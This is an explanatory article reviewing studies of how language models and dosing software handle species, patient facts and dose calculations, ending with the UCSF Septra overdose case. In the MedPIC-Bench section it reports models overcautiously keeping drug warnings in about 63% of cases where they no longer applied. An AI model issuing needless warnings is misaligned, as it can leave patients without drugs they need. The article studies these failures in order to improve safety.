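The factual scores probably make the models look worse than they are. When a veterinary expert checked 100 of the vets' answers, only 85 were correct, so a model could lose points for a correct answer. The models tested are also older than today's best. But only 328 of the 2,000 text questions were about cats, and the main results combine cats and dogs, so a model that treated cats as small dogs could still get a fairly good overall score.

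Giving models a veterinary reference to consult raised the factual scores of 12 of the 18 models on text questions, but it did not solve the problem. GPT-4.1's score rose only from 0.569 to 0.571. In one case, an irrelevant passage led a model to ignore the picture and make the wrong diagnosis.

Newer models can at least quote their sources accurately. *VetScore* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 67 questions based on real ones from a veterinary service and required them to support each claim with a quotation. Gemini 3.1 Pro's quotations matched the source word for word 93% of the time, and nearly all the others differed only in formatting or were faithful paraphrases. Mistral Small 4, a smaller model, fabricated more than 14% of its quotations.

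Kartáč and colleagues also developed a score that counts an unsupported claim more heavily if it could do more harm. On their five-point scale of harm, one claim at the top level counts as much as four lower-level claims combined. An unsupported drug dose therefore counts far more than an unsupported publication date. But the score measures whether the quotation supports the claim, not whether it applies to the patient. If an answer about a cat took its dose from a study of dogs and didn't mention the dogs, the claim could still pass.

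### Human pathology models and dogs' tissue

Arora (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, tested whether models trained on human tissue could recognise breast cancer in dogs. The main model, CPath-CLIP, converts a microscope picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes it. The basic test worked like this:

1. Average the embeddings of known tumour pictures to get a reference point for tumours, and do the same for normal tissue.
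2. Calculate the embedding of a new picture of a dog's tissue.
3. Label the picture according to which reference point its embedding is more similar to.

With reference points from human tissue, the pathology model CPath-CLIP had an area under the curve of 63.96% (guessing gives 50%) on more than 20,000 pictures. Another pathology model, H-optimus-0, scored 79.63%.

Arora attributes CPath-CLIP's low score to "embedding collapse". In dogs' breast tissue, the two reference points had a cosine similarity of 0.9984, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction. They were only about 3 degrees apart, so any new picture was almost equally similar to both. According to Arora, the embeddings mostly reflect the species and the general structure of the tissue, which obscures the signs of cancer.

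Arora then replaced the reference points with embeddings of written descriptions of tumours and normal tissue:

| Reference points | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Averages of human pictures | 63.96% |
| Descriptions that name the dog | 64.79% |
| Descriptions that name the human | 72.33% |
| General descriptions | 77.83% |
| Descriptions of what the tissue looks like | 78.28% |

Naming the wrong species in the prompt worked better than naming the correct one, which barely helped. When the descriptions of tumours and normal tissue both contained words such as "canine" and "mammary", their embeddings became too similar to separate the two. Developers therefore can't assume that a model will adapt to a species because the prompt names it.

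The study does not show that the change of species caused most of the errors. CPath-CLIP also did poorly with reference points from dogs' own tissue, scoring 64.89% in the main results and 71.20% in another passage of the paper. Using reference points from human tissue instead therefore lowered its score by somewhere between 1 and 7 percentage points, and H-optimus-0's by about 5. Arora also lists 505 human tumour pictures but no normal human ones, so it is unclear where the human reference point for normal tissue came from. CPath-CLIP was not tested on human tissue, so nobody can tell how much better it does on the species it was trained for.

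### Models for veterinary images

Training on animals made a clearer difference for X-rays. In *V-REX*, Elsner, McNally and colleagues (2026) trained a small model from scratch on 15 million pairs of veterinary images and text. Most of the team work for Mars Petcare. They had the model write X-ray reports and compared its findings with those in vets' reports. They used the F1 score, which is high only if a model reports most of the real findings and few false ones.

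V-REX scored 0.40, and OpenAI's general-purpose o3 model, released in April 2025, scored 0.2. PaliGemma, another general model, reached 0.38 after full training on the same veterinary data. Training on animal data therefore seems to matter more than V-REX's special design.

With a score of 0.40, V-REX still missed or invented many findings. The o3 model also did the grading, so its mistakes in reading the reports affect all of these scores. The results are not broken down by species, and a model that works well on dogs may do worse on cats or rabbits.

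*VetClaw* (Hasan, AlSobeh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two general models could tell four skin diseases in dogs apart. From photographs, they were right only 32% and 33% of the time. Given a description of the symptoms instead of a photograph, they were right 69% and 100% of the time. The descriptions may have given away the answer, as Hasan and colleagues acknowledge.

VetClaw checks a photograph's resolution, file size, blur, brightness and file type before sending it to the model. These checks would not stop a sharp, well-lit photograph of the wrong species. In one example, the model's output was "Dental Disease in Cat", so it had chosen both the species and the disease. If it labelled a dog as a cat, the software would have no separate record of the species to compare with the output.

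### The missing tests

None of these studies measures whether a system detects that its patient is an animal. Researchers could test this by leaving the species out of a dosing question and counting how often the system asks for it, refuses to answer or gives a human dose. They could also send animals' X-rays to software for human patients and count how many it rejects.

There appear to be no published results from either kind of test, so a clinic or pharmacy that wants to buy such a system has no error rate to look up. The nearest evidence is the earlier test in which an X-ray classifier received a photograph of a cat and reported most of the conditions on its list. An X-ray of a cat's chest should be harder to reject than that photograph, because it looks like a human chest X-ray.

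*MIRAGE* (2026) found that models can also make a diagnosis from a picture the user never supplied, without mentioning that it is missing. Suppose an owner tries to send a photograph of a dog's rash with only the words "What is this?", and the upload fails. Nothing in the message shows that the patient is a dog, so the model might diagnose a human disease.

A good test would include a version of each question that names the species, one that only hints at it ("she has stopped using the litter tray"), and one that gives no clue. A general chatbot's answer to the third is hard to judge, because nearly everyone who asks about a dose without mentioning an animal is asking about a person, and a chatbot that always asked for the species would annoy most of its users. But in a pharmacy that serves both people and animals, asking is a small inconvenience compared with the harm it could prevent.

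### How animals end up in systems for people

Pharmacies for people also fill prescriptions for pets. The FDA, the US drug regulator, warns that their pharmacists may not know some abbreviations that vets use. According to a University of North Carolina summary of dispensing errors, a prescription may not include the species, size or breed. In a 2017 survey cited in dvm360's *Pharmacy relations 101*, 91% of pharmacists in North Carolina said they had no previous training in veterinary pharmacology.

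The dose on a prescription may not reveal a mistake. *Dispensing Mistakes Can Happen to Pets, Too* (Pharmacy Times, 2019) explains that US law lets vets prescribe a drug for a species, dose or purpose that is not on its label. A dose that would be an obvious error for a person may be correct for a dog. Software that used human limits would therefore block some correct prescriptions and accept a small dose of acetaminophen for a cat, even though the drug is toxic to cats.

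Pharmacies also have to keep the animal's record separate from its owner's. *Don't Chase Your Tail With Pet Rxs*, from Pharmacist's Letter, advises against dispensing a pet's drugs under the owner's name and birth date. If a pharmacist does this, the software will probably check the drug against the owner's age, allergies and other medicines. The same source suggests adding "K9" or "feline" to the animal's name, or using a species code. A code is better for software, which may read "K9" as part of the name.

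Other animals never reach a pharmacist because their owners treat them at home. According to Hovda, well-meaning owners often give pets human painkillers and don't realise their mistake until the animal falls ill. Kim and colleagues note that many owners also ask AI systems about their pets' symptoms. An app made for pets can treat every patient as an animal, but a general chatbot has only what the owner types or uploads. An owner who has spent all day looking after a sick cat may not think to mention the species.

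### Species as a required field

The most direct safeguard is to make species a required field, and to have ordinary code enforce it:

1. The field starts empty, with no default, and the software gives no dose until someone fills it in.
2. The species determines which drug reference the software uses. For a cat, it cannot open the entries for people or dogs.
3. If the reference rules out a drug for that species, the software blocks the order. If there is no entry, it passes the case to a person.
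4. The order and the label show the species next to the dose.

This would have stopped ChatGPT's acetaminophen answer, because the code would have found the contraindication before the model could calculate a dose. It also doesn't depend on the model to find the right passage in a reference, which was a weakness in Kim and colleagues' test.

There is little direct evidence of how many errors such a field prevents. Järvinen, Kiiski and colleagues (2026), in *When good intentions go wrong*, studied 87 Finnish malpractice claims involving medication errors in animals and counted 148 errors, including 16 improper doses and 16 failures to consider a contraindication. They suggest software that calculates dose ranges for different species, but did not test any. Claims over-represent serious harm, so the study can't show how common these errors are in everyday practice.

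Recording an animal's species is not enough if nothing uses that information. In *First opinion practice electronic health records are a useful source*, Petrou, Davies and colleagues (2025) searched UK veterinary records that include each animal's species. The errors they found included vaccines intended for another species. A check that compared the vaccine with the recorded species could have caught a mistake in the order, but not a case where the vet ordered the right vaccine and then picked up the wrong vial.

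The main weakness of the species field is that the entry can be wrong. If a receptionist registers a cat as a dog, the software will use the reference for dogs. An acetaminophen dose of 40 mg/kg is well below the level at which dogs show signs of poisoning, but within the usual toxic range for cats. In this respect a wrong entry is worse than an empty one, which would have stopped the order.

Other facts in the record can reveal some wrong entries. A six-year-old patient who weighs 4 kg is almost certainly not human, but could be either a cat or a small dog. A breed entry of "Siamese" would settle this. A photograph would also help, because cats and dogs are easy to tell apart. Before handing over a drug, staff can also ask the owner what kind of animal it is for, without suggesting the answer.

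Even when the species is entered correctly, the software can't distinguish a collie with the MDR1 mutation from other dogs. For ivermectin and similar drugs, it also needs the breed or the result of a genetic test.

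## How language models use age, pregnancy, kidney function and other patient facts

Software that knows who the patient is still needs other facts about them before it can judge a dose. *MedGuardBench* (Khosravi, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 400 mg of ibuprofen, which is fine for a healthy adult but dangerous for someone who has poor kidney function or takes the blood thinner warfarin.

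Suppose someone with kidney disease asks a chatbot about ibuprofen. The chatbot could wrongly approve the dose for any of these reasons:

- The person doesn't mention the disease, and the chatbot doesn't ask.
- The person mentions the disease, and the chatbot ignores it.
- The chatbot would normally warn against the drug, but typos in the message change its answer.

A form with a question about kidney disease would help only if the person had forgotten to mention it.

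### Answering when a fact is missing

*Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice missing facts in everyday questions about acetaminophen (paracetamol) and ibuprofen. Its benchmark, DoseBench, has 230 questions, most of them from Reddit. Two people labelled each question using the dosing limits on US packages. The dose is allowed in 74 questions and breaks a rule in 114. The other 42 lack a necessary fact or need a clinician's judgement. In one of these, someone asks whether they can take another 500 mg of paracetamol because the first 500 mg didn't work, but doesn't say when they took the first dose.

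Eight models answered each question five times, and the most common answer counted. Their instructions were to choose "ambiguous" if they didn't have enough information.

| Model | Correct overall | Forbidden doses approved | Ambiguous questions recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 44.8% | 60.5% | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.3% | 48.2% | 9.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 53.0% | 14.0% | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 62.2% | 22.8% | 69.0% |
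| GPT-5.6-terra | 54.8% | 14.9% | 78.6% |

The other three models (Llama-3-8B and two more versions of Qwen2.5) fell between these extremes. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to safety here, since a model that always answered "no" would score 49.6%. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B had almost the same accuracy, but GPT-4o-mini approved more than three times as many forbidden doses.

In one case, GPT-4o-mini approved 2,000 mg of paracetamol twice a day. It checked the daily total against the 4,000 mg limit but did not apply the 1,000 mg limit for a single dose. It rated its confidence at 9 out of 10. Its average confidence rating was nearly as high for wrong answers as for right ones.

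The two newest models were the best at recognising ambiguous questions. Kousar and colleagues ran both with reasoning turned off, so they might do better in normal use.

DoseBench doesn't test whether models ask about kidney disease, age or pregnancy. The people who labelled the questions assumed a healthy adult unless the question suggested otherwise, so a model that makes the same assumption loses no points. The facts missing from the questions are mostly the times and sizes of earlier doses.

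### Facts held outside the record

A patient's record may give a model hundreds of entries but omit the one that matters. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b review the medicines of real patients in north-west England. They chose 300 patients with simple and complex needs from the records of 2.1 million adults, and 277 had usable data. An experienced clinician then checked the model's reviews.

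The model flagged all 206 patients who needed a change and wrongly flagged 12 of the 71 who didn't. But it got everything right, including what to do about each problem, for only 130 of the 277 patients (46.9%). Of the 178 failures Normand and colleagues counted, 25 were factual errors, such as naming the wrong ingredient in a drug. In the other 153, the model failed to account for the patient's situation or how care works in practice.

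Some of these failures happened because the record was incomplete or out of date:

- A 39-year-old woman with type 1 diabetes had no insulin prescription in her record, and the model recommended starting insulin urgently. She must already have been taking it, because people with this disease need insulin to survive. Her supply came from a hospital service, which the GP record didn't show. A second supply on top of the first could have lowered her blood sugar dangerously.
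- A 32-year-old woman was taking the contraceptive pill, and her record showed a pregnancy from five months earlier. The model recommended stopping the pill immediately, without first checking whether she was still pregnant.

Some of these failures may have occurred because the model could not ask questions and its instructions pushed it to recommend specific actions. It also received only coded entries, without the doctors' full notes.

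The clinician saw the model's answers before judging each case, which probably made agreement more likely. Normand and colleagues estimate that this raised the model's apparent accuracy at deciding who needed a change by at least 8 percentage points. But the clinician judged that about 92% of the failures would have caused at most mild harm if someone had followed the advice without checking it, and one could have caused severe harm.

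### Facts that don't change the answer

Researchers can test whether a model uses a patient fact by changing the fact and seeing whether the answer changes. *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this with MedPIC-Bench, a set of 467 multiple-choice questions based on published prescribing rules. In 284 of the questions, the patient's details are fixed. The other 183, which include 89 linked pairs, test whether a model responds when a detail changes.

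One rule concerns the painkiller tramadol. Older adults need a lower dose of its immediate-release form if their creatinine clearance, a measure of kidney function, is below 30 millilitres per minute. A pair based on this rule works as follows:

1. A 73-year-old man with back pain has a clearance of 52. The question lists four painkillers, including tramadol, and asks which of them need a lower dose because of his kidneys. The correct answer is "None of the above".
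2. In the matching case, his clearance is below 30, and the correct answer is tramadol.

A model that always warns about tramadol gets one of these right without using the clearance, but it would have to use the clearance to reliably get both right.

Lingshu-32B, a medical model, failed the case with a clearance of 52. Its output included the number and initially gave "None of the above" as the correct answer. It then returned to the general risk that tramadol builds up in people with weak kidneys, and the model chose tramadol.

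Hou and colleagues tested 28 models. Twelve were medical models from the HealthGPT-Pro, MedGemma, Lingshu, Hulu-Med, HuatuoGPT-o1, Fleming-R1 and Baichuan-M2 families. Nine were general open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, GPT-OSS and Qwen3.5 families. The other seven were DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.5-Plus and the five general models at the top of the table below.

| Model | Fixed cases | Changed cases | Warning needed | Warning no longer needed | Both halves of a pair |
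|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.7% | 69.9% | 74.6% | 77.9% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 63.4% | 70.4% | 61.8% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.2% | 52.5% | 63.4% | 42.6% | 29.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.6% | 48.1% | 62.0% | 35.3% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.6% | 44.8% | 63.4% | 27.9% | 20.2% |
| MedGemma 27B | 67.6% | 51.4% | 76.1% | 32.4% | 23.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.7% | 33.3% | 53.5% | 10.3% | 5.6% |
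| Average of all 28 | 63.6% | 45.1% | 57.7% | 37.1% | 20.0% |

Every model did worse on the changed cases than on the fixed ones. The two sets contain different questions, so the changed facts may not explain the whole drop from 63.6% to 45.1%. The pairs are better evidence of the effect of changed facts, because the two halves of each pair are nearly identical. The average model got both halves right only 20.0% of the time, and the best model 48.3%.

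Models kept a warning in about 63% of cases where it no longer applied, and failed to give one in 42% of cases where it was needed. Missing a warning is usually the worse error, because the patient may take a drug that harms them, but an unnecessary warning can also leave someone in pain or without a drug they need.

The question format may exaggerate the number of unnecessary warnings. When a warning no longer applies, the correct answer is often "None of the above", which models tend to avoid. Normand and colleagues cite a study in which accuracy on medical exam questions fell from as much as 85% to 60% when this became the correct answer. But the format can't explain every unnecessary warning, because models often gave a reason for wrongly keeping one, as Lingshu-32B did with tramadol. Their explanations mentioned the changed fact in 85.6% of the wrong answers to these questions.

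Models did best when the rule depended on pregnancy, getting 84.5% of the changed cases right. They scored 51.5% when it depended on kidney function or a dose limit, 46.8% when it depended on age, and 30.0% when it depended on another medical condition. Hou and colleagues suggest that pregnancy is easier because it is directly linked to well-known warnings, while the other facts often limit when a warning applies.

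Medical training helped unevenly. MedGemma, the medical version of Gemma 3, was the best of all 28 models at giving necessary warnings, but it still kept most of the unnecessary ones. Newer models weren't always better. Gemini improved greatly between versions 2.5 and 3.1, but GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-5. Stronger models have appeared since and may score higher.

### Kidney function in real patients

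*AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function* (2026), a study from Leipzig University, used the medication lists of 100 older hospital patients. The researchers gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Scite each patient's kidney function, drugs and doses, and asked whether any dose should change. They asked in both English and German, then repeated the questions eight days later, producing 1,600 answers in total. A pharmacist scored the answers for correctness, completeness and the quality of their sources.

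ChatGPT, Copilot and Scite gave worse answers as kidney function fell. The correlations were weak (0.22 to 0.36), but the link between poor kidney function and potential harm was somewhat stronger (0.40 to 0.48). A likely reason is that patients with healthy kidneys seldom need a change, so a chatbot that recommends none is usually right. If so, the patients who most need a change would get the worst advice. Only eight of the 100 patients had severely reduced kidney function, and none had kidney failure, so the study can't show how the chatbots handle the most difficult cases.

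The answers came from models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash in October 2024, so the scores are out of date. The questions also left out facts that some doses depend on, such as body weight, which can affect the dose of the blood thinner apixaban. In the NHS study, gpt-oss-120b recommended a lower dose of apixaban for a 68-year-old man because of his kidney function alone, although the guidelines also required him to be over 80 or weigh less than 60 kg.

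### Choosing a drug and checking one

Models may also use the same fact differently depending on the task. In *RxSafeBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025), models read a simulated consultation and chose between a safe and effective drug, a drug that would treat the illness but was dangerous because of the patient's condition or other medicines, and a drug unrelated to the illness.

Eight older models chose correctly 44% of the time when the danger came from the patient's condition, but 28% when it came from another medicine, which is below the 33% expected from guessing. This suggests that the models tended to choose the drug that treated the illness without accounting for the interaction.

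This is the opposite of MedPIC-Bench, where models warned too much. Hou and colleagues asked models which drug needed a warning, whereas Zhao and colleagues asked them which drug to give. A model may therefore be too cautious when it checks a prescription and not cautious enough when it writes one. But the two studies also tested different models, and Zhao and colleagues identified the safe drugs automatically from a database, so some of the answers they counted as correct may be wrong.

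A model can judge whether a prescription is safe without using the patient's details. Khosravi and colleagues used a language model to help write 5,001 cases, then asked other models whether the prescription in each was safe. Qwen3-14B, for example, was right 84% of the time. But removing the patient's profile hardly changed the accuracy of models without special training. They seem to have relied on clues in the rest of the case, much as some image models can answer questions about an X-ray without using the image.

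### Typos, tone and gender

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, used a language model to change details in patients' messages that shouldn't matter, while keeping the medical facts the same. The model added typos, extra spaces, and uncertain or dramatic language, and swapped or removed signs of gender. Four models, including GPT-4, then decided whether each patient should manage at home, visit a clinic, or have a laboratory test or something similar.

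Language models' advice to manage at home rose by 7% to 9% for all nine kinds of altered message, according to MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*. Dramatic and informal language had the largest effect. The models also made about 7% more errors for women, and more often told them to stay at home, even when the researchers removed every sign of gender.

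Models often give different answers to the same message, but random variation would not shift the advice in the same direction for every kind of change. The typos and extra spaces imitate messages from people with limited English or little experience with computers, so these patients could get worse advice than others with the same symptoms.

A follow-up suggests that the shift may send few patients home by mistake. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared four models with 36 medical students. Changes in tone and gender affected the models' answers more than the students'. But the models almost never recommended managing at home, while the students recommended it much more often. If a model sends nearly everyone to a clinic, a small shift towards managing at home may leave few patients without the care they need, though it is still unfair to those affected.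 All four models are now old, and the students often disagreed with each other.

Newer models may be less sensitive to such details. Normand and colleagues added a line to each NHS patient's record stating that the patient was White, Asian or Black. The model's average scores were almost identical for the three groups (0.472, 0.474 and 0.471). A large difference in overall quality is therefore unlikely, but the advice to individual patients could have changed without affecting the average.

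### Required fields and clarifying questions

The simplest remedy for a missing fact is a required field, as with species. Software can't ask for every fact about a patient, but it can ask for the ones that the rules for prescribing a drug depend on. These include age, weight and kidney function for apixaban, and kidney function for tramadol in an older adult.

Each field also needs a date. A pregnancy recorded five months ago may have ended, and an old kidney result may no longer be accurate. Each field should allow "unknown", because people who have to enter something may guess, and those cases should go to a person. A medication list also needs a way to show that a hospital supplies a drug, which would have prevented the insulin mistake. But in Hou and colleagues' test the decisive fact was always present, so a complete form can't guarantee that a model will use what is in it.

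A model can also ask for a missing fact if it notices that the fact is missing. Kousar and colleagues added a one-sentence checklist to the prompt that told models to check the strength, earlier doses, timing and 24-hour total, and whether anything was missing. All eight models then approved fewer forbidden doses and recognised more of the ambiguous questions.

GPT-5.4-mini approved none of the 114 forbidden doses and recognised 40 of the 42 ambiguous questions, but it got only 31 of the other 188 questions right, presumably because it labelled most of them ambiguous too. These errors may matter less in an app that can ask the user for more details, because an unnecessary question takes a few seconds while a forbidden dose could damage the liver. The models couldn't ask questions in DoseBench, so the benchmark can't show whether they would ask useful ones or use the replies correctly.

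### Rules from drug labels

Kousar and colleagues also put the dosing rules from the drug labels into the prompt. All eight models gave more correct answers, but six became worse at recognising ambiguous questions. GPT-5.4-mini's recognition rate fell from 69.0% to 33.3%. Once a model has the rules, it may be more likely to calculate an answer, even if it has to assume a fact the user left out.

Combining the rules with the checklist worked better for the two newest models. GPT-5.6-terra's accuracy rose from 54.8% to 62.2%, and it recognised ambiguous questions almost as well as before. It approved slightly fewer forbidden doses, but still approved 12.3% of them.

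As with identity checks, ordinary code would apply the dosing rules more consistently than a model, but it must first extract the facts from informal text. Kousar and colleagues wrote a simple program to do this, but it could process only 38 of the 230 questions and got 13 of those right. It failed mostly because it couldn't work out when the person had taken each dose. It also assumed that the next dose would be the recommended one, so it couldn't have caught the 2,000 mg dose of paracetamol. An app could avoid both problems by having the user enter the amounts and times in separate fields and applying the rule in code.

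A coded rule allows for a justified exception only if someone has written that exception into it. In the NHS study, eight coded rules for safe prescribing flagged 73 patients. The clinician agreed that the flagged problem needed action in 51 cases. In 20 of the other 22, the clinician found a different problem, so the rules were still useful for choosing whose medicines to review. Normand and colleagues started with ten rules but dropped two because of mistakes in the code, so hospitals need to test their rules as well as their models.

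Training can also teach models to use patient facts. Khosravi and colleagues trained models to write out a check of how each patient fact affects the prescription before giving a verdict. Qwen3-14B's false-alarm rate was 7.2% after this training, compared with 13.4% after ordinary training, and the model still caught 96% of unsafe prescriptions. Putting a ready-made check in the prompt didn't have the same effect, so the benefit seems to come from the model writing the check itself.

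More than half of the prescriptions in that test were unsafe. If 1 in 20 were unsafe, about 41% of the prescriptions flagged by a model with the same error rates would actually be unsafe. The trained models also produced many false alarms on real patients' records, which were more complicated than the invented ones.

### Paired test cases

A hospital can use pairs like Hou and colleagues' to test a model before relying on it. With two more versions of the tramadol case, the test would cover all three kinds of failure:

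| Version of the case | What the model should do |
|---|---|
| Clearance of 25 | Recommend a lower dose |
| Clearance of 52 | Recommend no change for kidney function |
| Clearance of 52, with typos in the message | Recommend no change for kidney function |
| No clearance given | Ask for it |

A model that always warns would fail the second and third versions, and one that assumes healthy kidneys would fail the first and fourth. The hospital should write cases like these for the drugs it uses most and those where a mistake would do the most harm, and have a pharmacist confirm the expected answers.

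As with agents, the hospital should run each version several times and compare how often each answer appears, because the same record can produce different answers. When Normand and colleagues repeated their reviews with identical records, patients whom the model had not flagged at first stayed unflagged only 62.9% of the time. The hospital should also repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model, since an update can make it worse at using patient facts.

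## Calculating a dose and limiting it

Once a system has the facts about a patient, it has to use them to calculate a dose. Most errors come from a wrong number or unit going into the formula, and some come from a formula that doesn't work for every patient's body. Computers rarely get the arithmetic wrong.

The simplest formula multiplies a dose per kilogram by the patient's weight:

dose (mg) = dose per kilogram (mg/kg) × weight (kg)

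At 15 mg/kg, a child who weighs 44 pounds (20 kilograms) should get 300 mg of acetaminophen. If someone enters the weight as 44 kilograms, the formula gives 660 mg, or 2.2 times the correct dose.

When a pump gives a drug continuously, it needs a rate, which depends on more inputs:

rate (mL/h) = dose (µg/kg/min) × weight (kg) × 60 / concentration (µg/mL)

Suppose the same child needs dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure, at 5 µg/kg/min from a bag containing 1,600 µg/mL. The correct rate is 3.75 mL/h, but using the wrong weight gives 8.25 mL/h. A wrong concentration causes a similar error. If the bag is twice as concentrated as the pump is set for, the child gets twice the dose.

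### Estimating kidney function

For drugs that leave the body through the kidneys, software also needs an estimate of how well the kidneys work. A common one is the Cockcroft–Gault formula, which gives creatinine clearance in millilitres per minute:

clearance = (140 − age) × weight / (72 × creatinine), multiplied by 0.85 for women

Creatinine is a waste product of muscle that healthy kidneys remove from the blood, measured here in mg/dL. Take an 80-year-old woman who weighs 50 kg and has a creatinine of 1.3. Her clearance is 60 × 50 / (72 × 1.3) × 0.85, or about 27. That is below 30, the cut-off in the tramadol rule described earlier. Several ordinary mistakes would move her above it:

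| What the software uses | Estimated clearance |
|---|---|
| The correct values | 27 |
| Her weight in pounds (110), read as kilograms | 60 |
| No entry for sex, so no reduction for women | 32 |
| An old creatinine result of 0.9 | 39 |

None of the wrong results looks strange for an 80-year-old, so a check on the clearance alone would not catch them.

The formula can also fail when every input is correct. It assumes that creatinine is steady, but if the kidneys suddenly stop working, creatinine takes days to build up, so the estimate may still look normal on the first day. People with very little muscle produce less creatinine, which makes their kidneys look healthier than they are.

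### A formula that fails in obese patients

Anaesthetists often use pumps that aim for a chosen concentration of a drug in the blood or brain. As Struys explains in *Target-controlled infusion and the obese patient*, the user picks a drug and a mathematical model of how the body handles it, then enters details such as the patient's weight, height, age and sex. The pump calculates the infusion rates needed to reach and maintain the target. It doesn't measure the drug in the patient's blood, so it depends on the model being right for that patient.

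Once the drug has spread through the body, the rate is simple to calculate:

rate = target concentration × drug clearance

Drug clearance is the volume of blood that the body clears of the drug each minute. Some models estimate it partly from lean body mass, which is roughly the patient's weight without fat, and some pumps calculate lean mass with the James equation. For women, with weight in kilograms and height in centimetres, it is:

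lean mass = 1.07 × weight − 148 × (weight / height)²

The subtracted term grows with the square of the weight, so at some point it grows faster than the first term. The turning point is where the slope is zero:

1.07 − 296 × weight / height² = 0

For a woman 170 cm tall, the equation's estimate of lean mass peaks when she weighs about 104 kg and falls with every kilogram she gains after that. The peak comes at a body mass index of about 36 for women of any height and about 43 for men, whose equation uses slightly different numbers.

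The table compares the James equation with the Janmahasatian equation, a 2005 alternative based on X-ray measurements of body composition, for a woman of this height:

| Weight | Lean mass, James | Lean mass, Janmahasatian |
|---|---|---|
| 70 kg | 50 kg | 44 kg |
| 104 kg | 56 kg | 55 kg |
| 140 kg | 49 kg | 63 kg |
| 205 kg | 4 kg | 73 kg |

The same underestimate of lean mass could give a patient too little painkiller and too much anaesthetic. In the Minto model for remifentanil, an opioid painkiller, less lean mass means lower clearance, so the pump gives less. For a 40-year-old woman weighing 140 kg, it would give about 9% less with the James value than with the newer one, and about 45% less at 205 kg. In the Schnider model for the anaesthetic propofol, less lean mass at the same weight means higher clearance, so the pump would give her about 21% more at 140 kg and about 71% more at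 205 kg.

These percentages show how much the choice of equation matters, but they don't establish the correct dose, because the two models were built around the James equation. An anaesthetist who sees her blood pressure fall can also lower the target. But checking the inputs won't reveal the problem, because her weight and height are correct. The pump's designers have to prevent it, for example by blocking its use in patients above the turning point or by holding lean mass at its highest value.

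### The San Francisco overdose

In July 2013, a 16-year-old boy with a rare genetic disease came to the children's hospital of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), for a colonoscopy. He was supposed to take one tablet of the antibiotic Septra that evening, but a nurse gave him 38½. Robert Wachter, then chief of hospital medicine at UCSF, built his book *The Digital Doctor* around the case.

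The overdose began when a resident, or doctor in training, tried to correct a drug order she had written in milligrams per kilogram. According to Salber, in *Wachter’s Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT*, the pharmacist told her to change the dose to 160 mg, the amount in one tablet. She typed 160, but the unit was still mg/kg, so the software multiplied 160 by the boy's weight.

*The Patient*, a chapter of The Digital Doctor, gives that weight as about 85 pounds, or 38.6 kg, which fits the number of tablets:

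160 mg/kg × 38.6 kg = 6,176 mg

6,176 mg / 160 mg per tablet = 38.6 tablets

That is 38½ tablets, to the nearest half. The boy got about one tablet for each kilogram he weighed because the dose per kilogram equalled the strength of one tablet. Wachter rounds this up to 39 pills in UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015).

Accounts differ on why the unit was mg/kg. EyeWorld (2017) attributes it to a default for children under 40 kg, and Salber to software that kept the unit from the previous order. Both may be true if the default set the unit of the first order and the second order kept it. In that case, the overdose might not have happened if the boy had weighed 1.4 kg more.

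Hours later he felt anxious, confused and numb all over, according to The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016). He then had a seizure and stopped breathing, but survived. The order had passed every safeguard on the way:

| Safeguard | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| Dosing by weight for small patients | The software applied it to a number that was already the full dose |
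| Alert to the resident | She assumed it was another needless alert and clicked past it |
| Pharmacist's review | The pharmacist saw the expected number, 160, and missed the unit |
| Dispensing robot | It packed as many tablets as the order called for |
| Bar-code scan at the bedside | The tablets matched the order |
| Nurse's judgement | She doubted the dose, but the scan confirmed it |
| The patient | His mother had told him he would probably have to take a lot of pills |

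The resident had learned to expect useless alerts. *The Doctor*, another chapter of the book, reports that even ordering Tylenol every four hours for a child with a fever triggered one. Colleagues had advised her to ignore the alerts, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Alert Fatigue*. The pharmacist also ignored an alert. In *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine*, Seegert (2015) reports Wachter's explanation that the staff saw what they expected to see.

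The nurse was working on an unfamiliar ward. The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor’s office* (2016) describes how she thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy, and then wondered whether the boy was in a research study. EyeWorld adds that she had given this drug only as a liquid or into a vein, so she had little sense of how many tablets were normal.

Skeptical Scalpel (2015) argues in *The downsides of automating health care* that twenty years earlier, a pharmacist counting out the tablets by hand would probably have questioned the order. That seems likely, but people also overlook suspiciously large quantities. In a case described by AHRQ PSNet, a nurse collected enough vials from around an emergency department for a tenfold overdose of the epilepsy drug phenytoin, and nobody commented.

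To catch the error, the software needed to compare the total dose with a fixed maximum and block any order above it. Even a maximum meant for adults would have worked. The highest usual dose of Septra, for a severe type of pneumonia, is about 20 mg/kg a day, or 1,400 mg for a 70 kg adult. The boy got more than four times that daily amount in one dose. The robot and the scan could not have caught the error because both relied on the order being correct. A list of allowed units would not have caught it because mg/kg is a normal unit for this drug.

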